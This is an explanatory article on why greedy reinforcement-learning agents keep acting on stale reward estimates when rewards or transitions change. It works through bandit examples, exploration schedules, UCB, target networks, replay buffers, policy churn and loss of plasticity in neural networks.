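# Why greedy reinforcement-learning agents can stay suboptimal when rewards drift, and how uncertainty estimates might prompt re-exploration

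## What is a greedy agent, and what can change around it?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, takes an action, receives a number (the reward) and moves to a new state. It sees only the rewards that follow its own actions, so it has to try some actions that may turn out badly. Researchers have used the method for board games, robot control and energy storage, among many other things. Most of the theory assumes that the rules connecting actions to rewards stay the same while the agent runs. When those rules change, an agent that learned its task well can keep acting on outdated estimates of reward.

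### States, values and the Q-learning update

The standard formal model is the Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and transition probabilities that give the chance of each next state for every state and action. Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay's tutorial slides, *Decision-Making under Non-Stationarity*, illustrate it with Frozen Lake, a small grid game in which the agent must cross ice with holes in it. The agent can move up, down, left or right, and it receives a positive reward for reaching the goal. Because the ice is slippery, the agent moves in the chosen direction with probability 0.8 and slides to each side, at a right angle, with probability 0.1.

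A policy is the rule by which the agent chooses an action in each state. To compare policies, we add up the rewards each one earns, multiplying a reward k steps away by γ^k, where the discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. The action value, or Q-value, written Q(s,a), is the total discounted reward the agent expects if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy afterwards.

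The agent does not know these values and has to estimate them. Q-learning, an algorithm from 1989, keeps one estimate for each state and action in a table and corrects an entry after every step:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\,\bigl[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\bigr]$$

Here r is the reward the agent just received and s' is the state it just reached. The term max Q(s',a') is the highest current estimate among the actions available in s', and the factor γ discounts it because those rewards lie one step further on. The sum r + γ max Q(s',a') is the target, a new estimate of the action's value. The prediction error is the target minus the old estimate, and the step size α, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of that error the agent corrects in one update. Suppose the old estimate is 0.5, the move brings no reward, and the best action from the new cell has an estimate of 0.8.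 With γ = 0.9, the target is 0.72 and the error is 0.22. With α = 0.1, the old estimate rises to 0.522.

The target includes another estimate from the same table. This is called bootstrapping, and it causes problems of its own once a neural network replaces the table. The target also uses the best next action, even if the agent takes a different one, which makes Q-learning an "off-policy" method. Singh et al. note that such methods can, at least conceptually, separate exploration from control, whereas a convergence proof for an "on-policy" method, which learns only from the policy it executes, has to specify the exploration in more detail.

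Q-learning still depends on exploration, though. In a fixed task, with a table, its estimates converge to the best achievable values if the step size α shrinks at a suitable rate and the agent keeps updating every state-action pair. The course notes *Q-Learning* assume that the step size is zero for every pair the agent did not just sample, so each update changes only the sampled pair's entry.

### Greedy choice, and why exploration usually fades

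Much of the problem remains even when there is only one state. This case is called the bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. The agent repeatedly faces the same choice, and what it chooses doesn't affect which options it has next. It has no future state to plan for, so γ can be zero, the value of an action is its average reward, and the update simplifies to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α[r − Q(a)].

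In a bandit with two actions, A always gives a reward of 1 and B always gives 0.5. Once an agent has tried both and learned their values, its greedy action, the one with the highest current estimate, is A. A purely greedy agent always takes the greedy action. The usual alternative is an ε-greedy agent, which picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the greedy one. With ε = 0.1, it takes B on 5% of steps, because half of its random picks are A.

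In this bandit, each of those steps loses 0.5 units of reward, or 25 units over 1,000 steps, and teaches the agent nothing new. This is why ε commonly starts high and is lowered during training. One schedule that theorists like sets ε to 1/t at step t. It produces about 7.5 random choices in the first 1,000 steps, so our agent loses roughly 2 units instead of 25. The random choices never stop entirely, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, but they become rare, with an average of 0.7 in the next 1,000 steps. Practical schedules tend to be cruder, lowering ε in a straight line to a small floor or to zero.

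Because real rewards are noisy, an agent needs to try each action more than once, but more tries reduce only some of its uncertainty. Suppose someone takes a new bus route to work and the first trip takes 30 minutes. She still does not know the route's average time because she has too little data. This is epistemic uncertainty, and more trips can reduce it. She also cannot know how long tomorrow's trip will take, because traffic varies from day to day. This is aleatoric uncertainty, randomness in the outcomes themselves, which no number of trips removes. If trip times have a standard deviation of 5 minutes, the standard error of her estimated average is 5/√n minutes after n trips. After 25 trips, the standard error is one minute, but individual trip times still have a standard deviation of 5 minutes.

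Exploration is useful because it reduces epistemic uncertainty, and a fixed task has a limited amount of that to reduce. The reward an action gave at step 10 is also still as informative at step 10,000 as when it arrived. In a fixed task, it therefore makes sense for an agent to explore a lot early and little later. However, an ordinary schedule for ε depends on the step count rather than on any measure of uncertainty, so it assumes that enough steps provide enough data.

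### What can change

All of this assumes that transition probabilities and reward functions do not vary with time, which *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Dynamically Varying Environments* (2020) lists among the basic assumptions of the field. A problem that violates this assumption is non-stationary.

Rewards and transitions can change separately or together. In Frozen Lake, a change in rewards would be a smaller reward at the goal or a new reward in another cell. A change in transitions would be slicker ice, for example with the intended move and the two sideways slides now equally likely. *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a review of agents that keep learning over long periods, treats changing goals as a change in the reward function alone, and notes that an agent can then keep learning about the parts of the environment that stay the same. This helps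 an agent that keeps a separate model of how the ice behaves. A plain Q-table doesn't separate the two, because each entry combines rewards and transitions into one number.

Small changes in transitions can matter more than their size suggests, since their effects accumulate over all later steps. Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay give a bound. Let η be an upper limit on the change in next-state probabilities, added up over all next states, for any state and action, and let no reward exceed R in size. Then the optimal action values move by at most

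$$\frac{\gamma\,\eta\,R}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

With γ = 0.9 and R = 1, no action value can exceed 10, and the bound allows a shift of up to 0.9 when η is only 0.01. By comparison, changing every reward by 0.01 could shift the values by at most 0.1. The bound is useful only for small changes. For the slicker ice just described, η is about 0.93 and the bound is 84, far larger than any difference that could occur.

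The timing of a change matters as much as its content. A problem is piecewise stationary if it stays fixed between abrupt changes, which occur at moments called change points. *Sample Efficient Experience Replay in Non-stationary Environments* (2025) represents this with a list of reward functions, where R_i applies from just after step T_{i−1} until step T_i, and a matching list for the transitions. Gradual drift consists of many small changes and has no change points.

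Both patterns appear in *Factored Adaptation for Non-Stationary Reinforcement Learning*, a 2022 paper that modifies Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. In one version, the transitions drift because a wind force follows 10 + 10 sin(0.005t), swinging smoothly between 0 and 20 about once every 1,260 steps. In another, the target speed, and with it the reward, follows 1.5 + 1.5 sin(0.2i), where i numbers the episodes, the separate runs that make up training. The target speed jumps between episodes and stays fixed within each one, a restriction the experimenters chose to keep learning stable. Both changes repeat, so discarding old knowledge is less attractive than it would be after a one-way change.

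In the setting of *Reinforcement Learning in Non-Stationary Environments* (Padakandla, Prabuchandran and Bhatnagar, 2019), the agent cannot see when the environment changes. Keplinger and Mukhopadhyay distinguish between whether the agent detects that something changed and whether it knows what the change was. Even if the agent detects a change on time, it still has to find out which action is now best.

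Now suppose the rewards in the two-action bandit change. For the first 1,000 steps, A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0.5, as before. From step 1,001 on, B gives 1.5 while A still gives 1, and the agent receives no notice. This is an abrupt change with a single change point. Under gradual drift, B's reward instead rises by 0.001 per step from the same moment until it reaches 1.5. B's reward rises by 1 in total in both cases, but under drift it takes 500 steps just to match A's.

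### Measuring the loss

A score for such problems needs a standard of comparison that changes when the problem does. Dynamic regret is the reward lost against an agent that always follows the policy that is best at that moment. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey, define it by a formula that comes to

$$D_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\,V_t^{*}(s_t) - V_t^{\pi}(s_t)\,\bigr]$$

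where D_T is the dynamic regret after T steps, V*_t is the value of the current state under the best policy for the rules in force at step t, and V^π_t is its value under the agent's own policy π. In a bandit each V is simply the average reward of the chosen action.

If the abrupt version stops at step 1,500, an agent that took A throughout has collected 1,500. Switching to B at exactly the right moment would have earned 1,000 + 500 × 1.5 = 1,750, so the agent's dynamic regret is 250. Older analyses often compare the agent with the best single action over the whole run instead. Always taking B would have earned 500 + 750 = 1,250, less than always taking A, so by that measure the agent that never reacted has zero regret. Run and Ding warn against fixed comparators for this reason. An agent that switched to B 100 steps late would have a dynamic regret of 50, and a useful measure should show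 the difference between that agent and the one that never switched. Only an experimenter who knows the true rewards can compute dynamic regret, so the agent itself cannot.

Under gradual drift, the agent that stays with A loses nothing until just after step 1,500. Some delay in reacting is therefore harmless, and a method that reacts to every small change may explore unnecessarily.

### An agent that no longer learns, and one that no longer looks

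Two agents can stay with A for different reasons. Suppose the developers of one agent switched learning off after training, which amounts to setting α to zero. Even if someone forced this agent to take B a thousand times, its estimate for B would remain 0.5, so no exploration scheme can help it adapt.

Frozen parameters alone do not put an agent in that position, though. Run and Ding's survey covers models whose parameters stay fixed after training but whose behaviour can still change, because their input includes recent actions and rewards. An agent can adapt as long as something that steers its choices still responds to new evidence.

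The other agent still learns, with α = 0.1, and updates its table after every step. Seven tries of B after the change would raise its estimate of B from 0.5 to 1.02, enough to make B the greedy action. Its learning rule works, but the agent does not make those tries because its estimates are still 0.5 for B and 1 for A.

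## Why does a greedy agent miss a better option?

How long an agent takes to correct its estimate of B depends on how often it tries B and how far each new reward moves the estimate. A bandit with slightly different numbers makes both easy to calculate. Action A gives an average reward of 0.6 and action B gives 0.4. After the agent has learned both values correctly, B's average rises to 0.9 and stays there. Individual rewards may vary, but for now we treat each one as equal to its action's average.

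A purely greedy agent takes A and receives 0.6, exactly as it predicted, so the prediction error is zero and no estimate changes. Its estimate of 0.4 for B is now stale, meaning that it was correct when last updated but no longer is. The agent loses 0.3 per step for as long as it runs, for a dynamic regret of 300 after 1,000 steps and 3,000 after 10,000.

Noise in the rewards can lead such an agent to try the better option. Suppose A gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise, and the agent's step size is α = 0.1. Four zeros in a row lower its estimate of A from 0.6 to 0.39, just below its estimate of B, so it tries B. The chance that the next four rewards from A are all zero is 2.6%, so the agent won't have to wait long for such a streak. But these streaks also send the agent to B while B is still worse, and they don't have this effect on an agent that averages thousands of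 past rewards.

### How many tries it takes

An ε-greedy agent with ε = 0.05 takes B on 2.5% of steps, or once in 40. With α = 0.1, each try of B moves its estimate a tenth of the way to 0.9. The estimate goes from 0.4 to 0.45, 0.495, 0.536, 0.572 and then 0.605, so the fifth try makes B the greedy action. Five tries take about 200 steps on average, during which the agent loses about 58 units of reward. The wait varies, and in 8% of runs the agent doesn't try B at all in the first 100 steps.

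The wait is much longer if the agent's estimate is a plain average of all the rewards an action has ever given. This amounts to a step size of 1/n on the n-th try, one of the shrinking schedules that guarantee convergence in a fixed task. Suppose the agent tried B 1,000 times before the change. After n further tries, B overtakes A when

$$\frac{1000 \times 0.4 + 0.9\,n}{1000 + n} > 0.6$$

which first happens at n = 667. At one try in 40 steps, that is about 27,000 steps and a loss of about 7,800. In general, an agent that tried B N times before the change needs about two thirds of N further tries, so the more evidence it gathered under the old rewards, the longer it takes to abandon them.

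A shrinking ε also lengthens the wait, because the agent tries B less often as time passes. With α = 0.1, five tries are enough. But if ε = 1/t and B improves at step 1,000, the expected number of later tries doesn't reach five until around step 22 million.

### Losses are visible, missed gains are not

Now suppose that B stays at 0.4 and A falls to 0.2. The agent takes A at nearly every step, so it receives the lower reward immediately and doesn't need random exploration to correct its estimate. With α = 0.1, its estimate of A drops to 0.39 after seven steps, and B becomes the greedy action. The agent loses only 1.4 units before it switches.

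A smaller fall in A's reward may not make the agent switch. If A drops to 0.45, the agent's estimate settles at 0.45, still above the 0.4 it has stored for B, so it stays with A. If B has meanwhile risen to 0.9, the agent now loses 0.45 per step, more than in the original example. The first prediction error after the drop, −0.15, was evidence of a change, but the greedy rule compares only the two current estimates.

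The table gives the time until B becomes the greedy action. The agent with plain averages is assumed to have already taken 40,000 steps at ε = 0.05, choosing A 39,000 times and B 1,000 times.

| Change | Purely greedy, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.05, α = 0.1 | ε = 0.05, plain averages |
|---|---|---|---|
| B rises to 0.9 | never | about 200 steps | about 27,000 steps |
| A falls to 0.2 | 7 steps | about 7 steps | about 40,000 steps |
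| A falls to 0.45 and B rises to 0.9 | never | about 80 steps | about 18,000 steps |

With plain averages, even a drop in the rewards the agent is receiving takes a very long time to change its choice, because 39,000 old rewards outweigh the new ones. A sensible step size lets the agent respond to that drop quickly, but no step size can help it notice that another action has improved, because it only sees rewards from the actions it takes.

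Bandit theory has a precise version of this asymmetry. *A single algorithm for both restless and rested rotting bandits* (Seznec, Menard and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which rewards can only fall, as when a listener gets bored with a genre of music or news goes out of date. Its algorithm, RAW-UCB, needs no random exploration. For each action, it averages the last h rewards, for every possible h, and adds a margin for sampling error that shrinks as h grows. It uses the smallest of these sums as an upper bound on the action's next reward, then takes the action with the largest bound.

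This works because an action whose reward can only fall will never yield more, on average, than it did in the past. Suppose that by step 40,000 the agent has tried B 1,000 times, with rewards of 0 or 1 that averaged 0.4. With the settings the theorem requires, the margin is about 0.15, so B's bound is about 0.55. As long as A's average reward is 0.6, the agent can safely stop trying B. If B's reward can rise, those 1,000 tries limit only its past average, and its current average may be above the bound.

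On any given problem where rewards fall abruptly, RAW-UCB's regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps T. Seznec and colleagues note that no algorithm can achieve this once rewards may also rise independently of the agent's actions. An earlier paper, *Rotting bandits are not harder than stochastic ones* (2018), similarly concluded that learning is no harder than in a fixed problem if an action's reward falls only when the agent takes that action.

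Even when rewards can only fall, the worst-case regret grows as T^{2/3} if many small falls can occur throughout the run, the same rate as when rises are allowed. The best action can keep changing by amounts too small to measure quickly, and knowing the direction of the changes doesn't help enough.

### The price of low regret

Trying B rarely saves reward while B is worse and delays the discovery once B is better. In 2011, Garivier and Moulines, in *On Upper-Confidence Bound Policies for Switching Bandit Problems*, turned this trade-off into a lower bound, a loss that no algorithm can avoid. Take any policy and let R be its expected regret over T steps of a fixed bandit problem. There is then a changed version of the problem, in which a poor action becomes the best one for some stretch of time, where the policy's expected regret is at least

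$$C\,\frac{T}{R}$$

The constant C depends on the gaps between the rewards and on how easily the agent can tell the action's new rewards from its old ones. The bound applies to abrupt changes and requires that the expected number of tries of the poor action in the fixed problem be above a fixed minimum and below a limit proportional to T.

The two-action example is enough to show a simplified version of the argument. Suppose a run lasts T = 1,000,000 steps and a policy has an expected regret of just 20 while B stays at 0.4. Each try of B adds 0.2 to the regret, so the policy tries B 100 times on average. If we divide the run into 200 blocks of 5,000 steps, the expected number of tries averages 0.5 per block, so at least one block has an expected number of 0.5 or less. The chance that the agent tries B at all in that block is therefore at most one half.

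Now suppose B rises to 0.9 at the start of that block. Until the agent tries B, it receives the same rewards as in the fixed problem, so it behaves the same way. It still has at least an even chance of never trying B in the 5,000 steps, which would add 1,500 to its regret, so its expected regret is at least 750. In general, if a policy's regret on the fixed problem is R, its expected regret on the changed problem is at least 0.015 × T/R, so halving the first doubles this lower bound. With a million steps, R equals the bound at about 122, and no policy can keep its regret below that figure on both problems. The figure grows with the square root of T, whereas the regret of good algorithms for fixed problems grows only with the logarithm of T.

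The result concerns the worst case. The choice of block depends on the policy, and a change at another time may reduce the agent's reward much less. An agent that happens to try B just after the rise will do well no matter how rarely it explores.

Upper-confidence-bound rules, or UCB for short, are among those good algorithms. They do not choose at random. A standard version for rewards between 0 and 1 takes the action with the largest value of

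$$Q(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_a}}$$

where Q(a) is the plain average of the action's rewards, t is the current step and n_a is the number of times the agent has taken the action. The square root is a bonus for actions with little data. It shrinks when the agent tries the action and grows very slowly while the agent leaves it alone, so a UCB agent never abandons an action completely. Its regret on a fixed problem grows as log T. Putting log T in place of R makes the lower bound T/log T, which is nearly proportional to T.

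If every reward equals its average, a UCB agent tries B about 500 times in the first 100,000 steps of our example. By then it returns to B roughly once in 1,300 steps, and by step 1,000,000 about once in 16,000. The bonus depends on how many times the agent has tried B, not how long ago, so a try from 900,000 steps earlier reduces the bonus as much as one from the previous step. If B's average reward rises just after a try near step 1,000,000, the agent loses about 4,800 in reward before it tries B again.

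Once the UCB agent takes B again, it recovers quickly, so almost all of its loss comes from the wait for that first try. The totals for A and B are nearly equal when the agent switches to B, and one reward of 0.9 raises B's average by more than the extra try lowers its bonus. The agent therefore takes B again, receives another 0.9, and stays with it. By contrast, the ε-greedy agent with plain averages tries B every 40 steps but needs 667 tries to recover.

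Seznec and colleagues observe that UCB methods for rewards that can rise all extend the basic rule with a change detector, random exploration, or a way of forgetting old rewards. Garivier and Moulines analysed two methods that forget old rewards, discounted UCB and sliding-window UCB.

### When the better option takes several steps

In a bandit, a single random choice is enough to try B, but in a problem with several states, a better policy may require a sequence of unfamiliar actions. For example, a shortcut might open in a grid world after the agent has learned the long way round, as in the textbook maze. Taking the shortcut might require five specific moves in a row, and at each of the five cells the greedy action would lead back towards the old route.

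With four actions and ε = 0.05, the agent makes a given non-greedy move with probability 0.05/4 = 0.0125. The probability of all five is

$$0.0125^5 \approx 3 \times 10^{-10}$$

or about 3 in 10 billion per attempt. At one attempt per second, the first success would take about a century on average. At the start of training, with ε = 1, the same five moves come up about once in 1,000 attempts. An agent could easily have found the route then, had it been open.

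Near misses do not help a basic Q-learning agent. If it makes four of the five moves and then turns back, it receives no new reward, so its estimates do not make another attempt more likely. Each update moves information back by only one step, so the first time the agent reaches the new reward, only the estimate for the fifth move rises. Even if this update makes the fifth move greedy, the agent must still make the other four by chance, with a probability of about 2 in 100 million.

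Sometimes an agent's current behaviour completely hides a change that one different action would reveal. Hernandez-Leal, Zhan and colleagues (2016) give an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma in *An exploration strategy for non-stationary opponents*. In each round, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 4 and the other player receives nothing. The learning agent first faces an opponent that always defects, and correctly learns to defect. The opponent then switches to tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's previous move.

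The agent has just defected, so its opponent defects too, and both receive 1, as before. This can continue forever, although steady cooperation would now bring the agent 3 per round. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues call this effect shadowing, a term they take from earlier work. If the agent cooperates once, it receives nothing in that round, just as it would have against the old opponent. The evidence that the opponent has changed comes one round later, when the opponent cooperates. An agent that judges the experiment only by its immediate reward would conclude that cooperation is still a mistake.

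Closer monitoring doesn't solve this without some exploration. MDP-CL, an earlier method from some of the same researchers, regularly learns a new model of the opponent and compares it with the old one. It misses some strategy switches because both models are learned from data on the same few situations. The researchers therefore argue that exploration should not decrease over time when opponents can change strategy. They also warn that random exploration is risky in games, since an unexpected move can provoke the opponent into switching to a strategy that may be worse for the agent.

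The most rewarding policy can also be poor at detecting changes, even when it produces some evidence of them. *Reinforcement Learning with an Abrupt Model Change* (Chen, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) discusses how much stock a business should hold when demand may shift. Keeping the inventory full reveals the shift fastest. A shop that stocks only ten units to save money sells ten whether eleven customers come or thirty, so its sales figures can hide a rise in demand. But a full inventory costs more to hold, so keeping it full may not be the policy that earns the most in the short run.

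### An experiment with a point of no return

In *Intrinsically Motivated Acquisition of Modular Slow Features for Humanoids*, Kompella and Wiskott (2017) measured how late in an exploration schedule a change can come before an agent stops adapting to it. Their agent chooses which of several data streams to observe, and at each decision it either stays with its current stream or switches to another at random. It aims to extract slow features, which are quantities that change slowly even though the raw signal changes quickly, such as an object's position in a video with flickering pixels. The agent has no outside task. Its reward is high when its learning is settling down quickly, so it comes to prefer the stream that is easiest to learn.

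The agent began with three streams. The first contained only zeros, and the second was easier to learn than the third, so the best policy was to stay with the second. The agent's ε fell over time, and when it dropped below a chosen level, the experimenters replaced the zeros with a signal that was easier to learn than the other two. The best policy was now to stay with the first stream. They repeated this for 14 such levels between 1 and 0.1, with ten random starts for each.

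The agent consistently moved to the new best stream if the replacement came while ε was above a threshold, apart from some mixed results close to the threshold, and settled on the old stream if it came later. Kompella and Wiskott call this threshold the "point-of-no-return". It lay between about 0.65 and 0.89, depending on a setting that controls an additional reward for refining what the agent has already partly learned. The agent became committed to the old stream earlier when this setting was larger. Changing the learning rate of the feature extractor made almost no difference.

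These thresholds are surprisingly high. An agent with ε = 0.65 still makes nearly two thirds of its decisions at random, so it was still exploring often when the new signal arrived. It probably failed to adapt for two reasons. First, its remaining exploration faded quickly. In a preceding experiment with similar settings, ε fell by 5% per decision once it was below 0.8, reaching 0.01 about 85 decisions later. Second, the agent estimated its rewards as a plain average, with a step size of 1/t, so its estimates changed slowly.

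The experimenters varied neither the decay schedule nor the averaging, so the thresholds describe this agent and do not give a safe ε for others. An agent that kept ε at 0.65 indefinitely would have had far more chances to find the new stream. The rewards also measured the agent's own learning progress, whereas the later experiments with deep agents reversed task rewards.

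## Why do a neural network's learning targets move even in a fixed task?

In the two-action example, each action has its own table entry, so the estimate for B stays at 0.4 until the agent takes B again. Tables are impractical when the state is a video frame or a robot's joint angles, because the agent may never see exactly the same state twice. Deep reinforcement learning therefore uses a neural network, a function with many adjustable parameters that takes a state and outputs a value estimate for each action. All states and actions share these parameters, an arrangement called function approximation.

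Unlike the fixed labels a network learns for photographs, a reinforcement-learning agent's targets move even if the rewards and transitions never change. The targets contain the agent's own estimates, which change with every update. Its data come from its own policy, which changes as it learns. And because states share parameters, an update for one state alters the estimates for others.

### A target that runs away

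A standard small example has two states and a single parameter, w. The agent estimates the value of the first state as w and the value of the second as 2w. It always moves from the first state to the second. There are no rewards anywhere, so both true values are zero and the correct w is zero.

Suppose w starts at 1, γ is 0.9 and the learning rate α, the network's version of the step size, is 0.1. The target for the first state is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the error is 0.8, so one update raises w to 1.08. The same update raises the estimate for the second state from 2 to 2.16, which moves the target to 0.9 × 2.16 = 1.944. The estimate has risen by 0.08 and the target by 0.144, so the error is now 0.864, larger than before. In general, each update gives

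$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(2\gamma w - w) = \bigl[1 + \alpha(2\gamma - 1)\bigr]\,w$$

With these numbers, every update multiplies w by 1.08, and after 100 updates w is about 2,200. A smaller learning rate slows the growth but doesn't stop it as long as γ is above 0.5. If the values were stored in a table, the second state's entry would stay at 2 and the first state's estimate would settle at 1.8, which is still wrong but doesn't grow without limit.

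Updates in the second state would counteract the growth of w. Suppose the episode ends there with no reward, so the target is zero. The estimate 2w changes twice as fast as w, so the update changes w by 0.1 × (0 − 2w) × 2 = −0.4w. This multiplies w by 0.6, which is enough to cancel six updates in the first state but not seven. If the agent updates both states equally often, w shrinks to zero. It grows without limit only if the training data contain far more updates in the first state than in the second. Whether the estimates are stable therefore depends on which states the data cover.

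### Target networks and replay buffers

The deep Q-network (DQN), a 2013 program that learned to play Atari video games, popularized Q-learning with neural networks. Agents like it commonly use two techniques to slow changes in the targets and the data.

Some agents use a target network, a second copy of the network that serves only to calculate targets. The agent overwrites the copy's parameters with the current ones at regular intervals and keeps them fixed in between, so the targets move in jumps. *Maintaining Plasticity in Continual Learning via Regenerative Regularization* (2023) still counts bootstrapping from a periodically updated target network as one of two sources of non-stationarity in reinforcement-learning data.

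In the two-state example, a target network slows the growth of w but does not stop it. The network holds the target at 1.8 while w approaches that value. If the agent copies its parameters into the target network every 100 updates, w is almost exactly 1.8 at the first copy, and the target then jumps to 3.24. w grows by a factor of 1.8 between copies, so it reaches about 360 after 1,000 updates. Without a target network, it would be above 10^33.

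A target network delays the agent's response to a real change in rewards. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) trained an Atari agent with DoubleDQN, a refinement of DQN, which copied its parameters to the target network every 120,000 frames, or about 33 minutes of play at 60 frames per second. New rewards enter the targets immediately, but new value estimates enter only at the next copy. Suppose a reward increases at the end of a five-move route that the agent already follows. The estimate for the fifth move responds at once, the estimate for the fourth after one copy, and the estimate for the first after four copies, or up to 480,000 frames. Generalisation between similar states can shorten this delay. In a bandit, the target is just the reward, so a target network adds no delay.

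The other device is a replay buffer, which stores past steps for the agent to sample at random during training. Successive video frames are nearly identical, so a network trained on them in order fits whatever the agent is doing at the moment. *Two-Time-Scale Learning Dynamics* (2026) gives the standard reasons for the buffer: it reduces the correlation between samples and makes better use of the data.

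A buffer also keeps old rewards in the training data. Suppose the agent in our two-action example stores its last 100,000 steps, explores with ε = 0.05, and fits each estimate to the average of the stored rewards for that action. If B's reward rises from 0.4 to 0.9, B's average passes A's 0.6 only when 40% of its stored rewards are new. This takes about 40,000 steps, during which the agent misses about 11,700 units of reward. With direct updates and α = 0.1, it took about 200 steps. If A's reward instead falls to 0.2, the agent stays with A until new steps fill half the buffer, which takes about 50,000 steps, compared with seven under direct updates. Real agents do not track the buffer's average this exactly, and the experiments with reversed rewards in the next section test how much the buffer matters.

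### When the policy steers away from its own errors

Some algorithms learn only from the latest policy's data, without a replay buffer. The best known is proximal policy optimization (PPO), which trains a policy network directly and limits how far each update can change it. The agent uses value estimates from a second network, the critic, to judge which actions turned out better than expected.

*Approximate Next Policy Sampling* (2026) describes how PPO failed in Four Rooms, a small grid world whose rules do not change. PPO began adjusting its policy while the critic's estimates were still poor. The critic overestimated the value of rarely visited areas, including the bottom room, and the policy there got worse. The policy then shifted to avoid those areas, so the agent never gathered the data that would have corrected the critic.

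This is the stale-estimate problem without any change in the environment. A wrong value estimate can lead the policy to avoid the evidence that would correct it, so both can persist, whether or not the estimate was ever right. The paper's remedy is to separate the policy that collects data from the target policy, whose values the critic estimates. The agent keeps collecting data but does not update the target policy until the value estimates have stopped changing much. With this delay, the agent found the optimal policy in Four Rooms.

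### One update changes a tenth of the choices

Networks usually learn from small random batches of data, and each update also changes the outputs for states outside the batch, a side effect researchers call churn. According to *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024), churn in the value estimates and churn in the policy add to each other as training continues.

To measure how often such an update changes the greedy action, Schaul and colleagues took states from the replay buffer and counted those in which a different action had the highest estimate after a single update. Across 15 Atari games, the greedy action changed in about 9% of states on average for DoubleDQN, although each update used only 32 stored steps. The average was about 6% for R2D2, a very different agent with a memory and 192 copies playing in parallel. At 10% per update, the greedy action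 in an average state changes a million times over a run of ten million updates.

These figures surprised specialists. In an informal survey of more than 50 practitioners, including three of DQN's inventors, the median guess was that it would take 1,000 updates for the greedy action to change in 10% of states. Even after performance had levelled off, the greedy action kept changing in about 5% of states per update. Many of these changes must be harmless, since the choice of button makes little difference in plenty of game situations.

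To find the cause of churn, the experimenters trained DoubleDQN normally for 50 million frames and then removed possible causes in turn. Churn stayed high when they fixed the policy that generated the data, and when they also replaced the bootstrapped targets with the discounted rewards that actually followed each step. It fell sharply only when they froze every layer except the last, which turned the rest of training into linear function approximation. An algorithm that widens the gap between the best and second-best estimates also reduced churn.

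Moving data and moving targets are therefore not the main causes of churn, although they can still make values diverge, as w did. Schaul and colleagues think churn requires both noisy updates and a deep network in which every update can affect every state. The evidence for this explanation is good but indirect. The freezing tests covered five games with three runs each, and Schaul and colleagues present the mechanism as a hypothesis.

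### Is churn a form of exploration?

If the greedy action keeps changing, an agent with ε = 0 still tries different actions. Schaul and colleagues tested this by training DoubleDQN in four ways. The ordinary agent had ε = 0.01 and acted with its constantly updated network. The second had ε = 0. The third kept ε = 0.01 but acted with the target network, so its policy stayed fixed for 120,000 frames at a time. The fourth had neither random actions nor rapid policy changes.

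In many games, the agent with ε = 0 did about as well as the ordinary one. Removing the rapid changes sometimes reduced performance even when the agent still took random actions, and removing both the changes and the random actions often made performance collapse completely. A greedy deep agent can therefore still explore. The purely greedy table agent from the previous section takes A forever if its rewards match its predictions, but a network's estimates for A and B can change without any new data about B.

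The experiment does not show that churn is enough from the start, because even the agents with ε = 0 took random actions at a decreasing rate during the first 2% of training. The collapse may also have a second cause. Agents of this kind correct overestimated actions by trying them, and an agent that acts with an old network tests old mistakes instead of current ones. The experimenters argue that the lag is negligible, since 120,000 frames is a tiny part of a 200-million-frame run.

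More importantly for our problem, the games did not change, so the experiment did not test whether churn leads an agent to an option that has improved. Schaul and colleagues expect churn to favour actions whose estimates are already close to the best. As a simple model of this effect, suppose the estimates for two actions fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 0.05. An action with an average estimate of 0.58 exceeds A's 0.6 about 39% of the time. B, at 0.4, exceeds A only 0.2% of the time, whereas an agent with ε = 0.05 takes B on 2.5% of steps. If B's stale estimate were 0.2, the chance would be below one in 100 million. The calculation doesn't use B's true reward, so the agent would not try B by accident any more often if that reward rose to 0.9.

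Churn has one advantage over ε-greedy exploration. A changed network can favour a different action in many neighbouring states at once, which could carry an agent through several unfamiliar moves in a row. ε-greedy exploration picks its random actions independently, and the next greedy action often undoes them. But for churn to carry the agent along a whole route, the estimated values of the actions on it would have to be close to those of the best actions, and after a long period of failure they usually won't be.

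### When a network loses the ability to learn

Suppose the agent does try B a thousand times, by chance or through a well-designed exploration scheme. A table with α = 0.1 would learn B's new value within a few dozen tries, but a neural network may not, because long training can reduce its ability to fit new targets, a problem called loss of plasticity.

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated loss of plasticity first without reinforcement learning. They trained a network on thousands of image-sorting tasks in a row, each with a new pair of categories, such as cats and houses. Every task came with labelled pictures, so the network did not have to find its data. It reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th, it did about as well as a linear model or worse, although the tasks had not become harder.

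They then used PPO to train a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant", and changed the friction of the floor every two million steps. PPO learned well until the first change and did progressively worse afterwards. PPO also failed when the friction stayed constant. Performance rose for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the robot failed in every episode.

Inside the network, most units had become dormant. A common type of unit calculates a weighted sum of its inputs. If the sum is positive, the unit outputs it; otherwise, it outputs zero. If the sum is negative for every input the agent meets, the output is always zero. The gradient, which the learning algorithm uses to adjust the unit's weights, is then also zero, so the unit stops learning. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) had found the same pattern in DQN and its successor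 Rainbow, where only a tiny fraction of units remained active in a changing environment.

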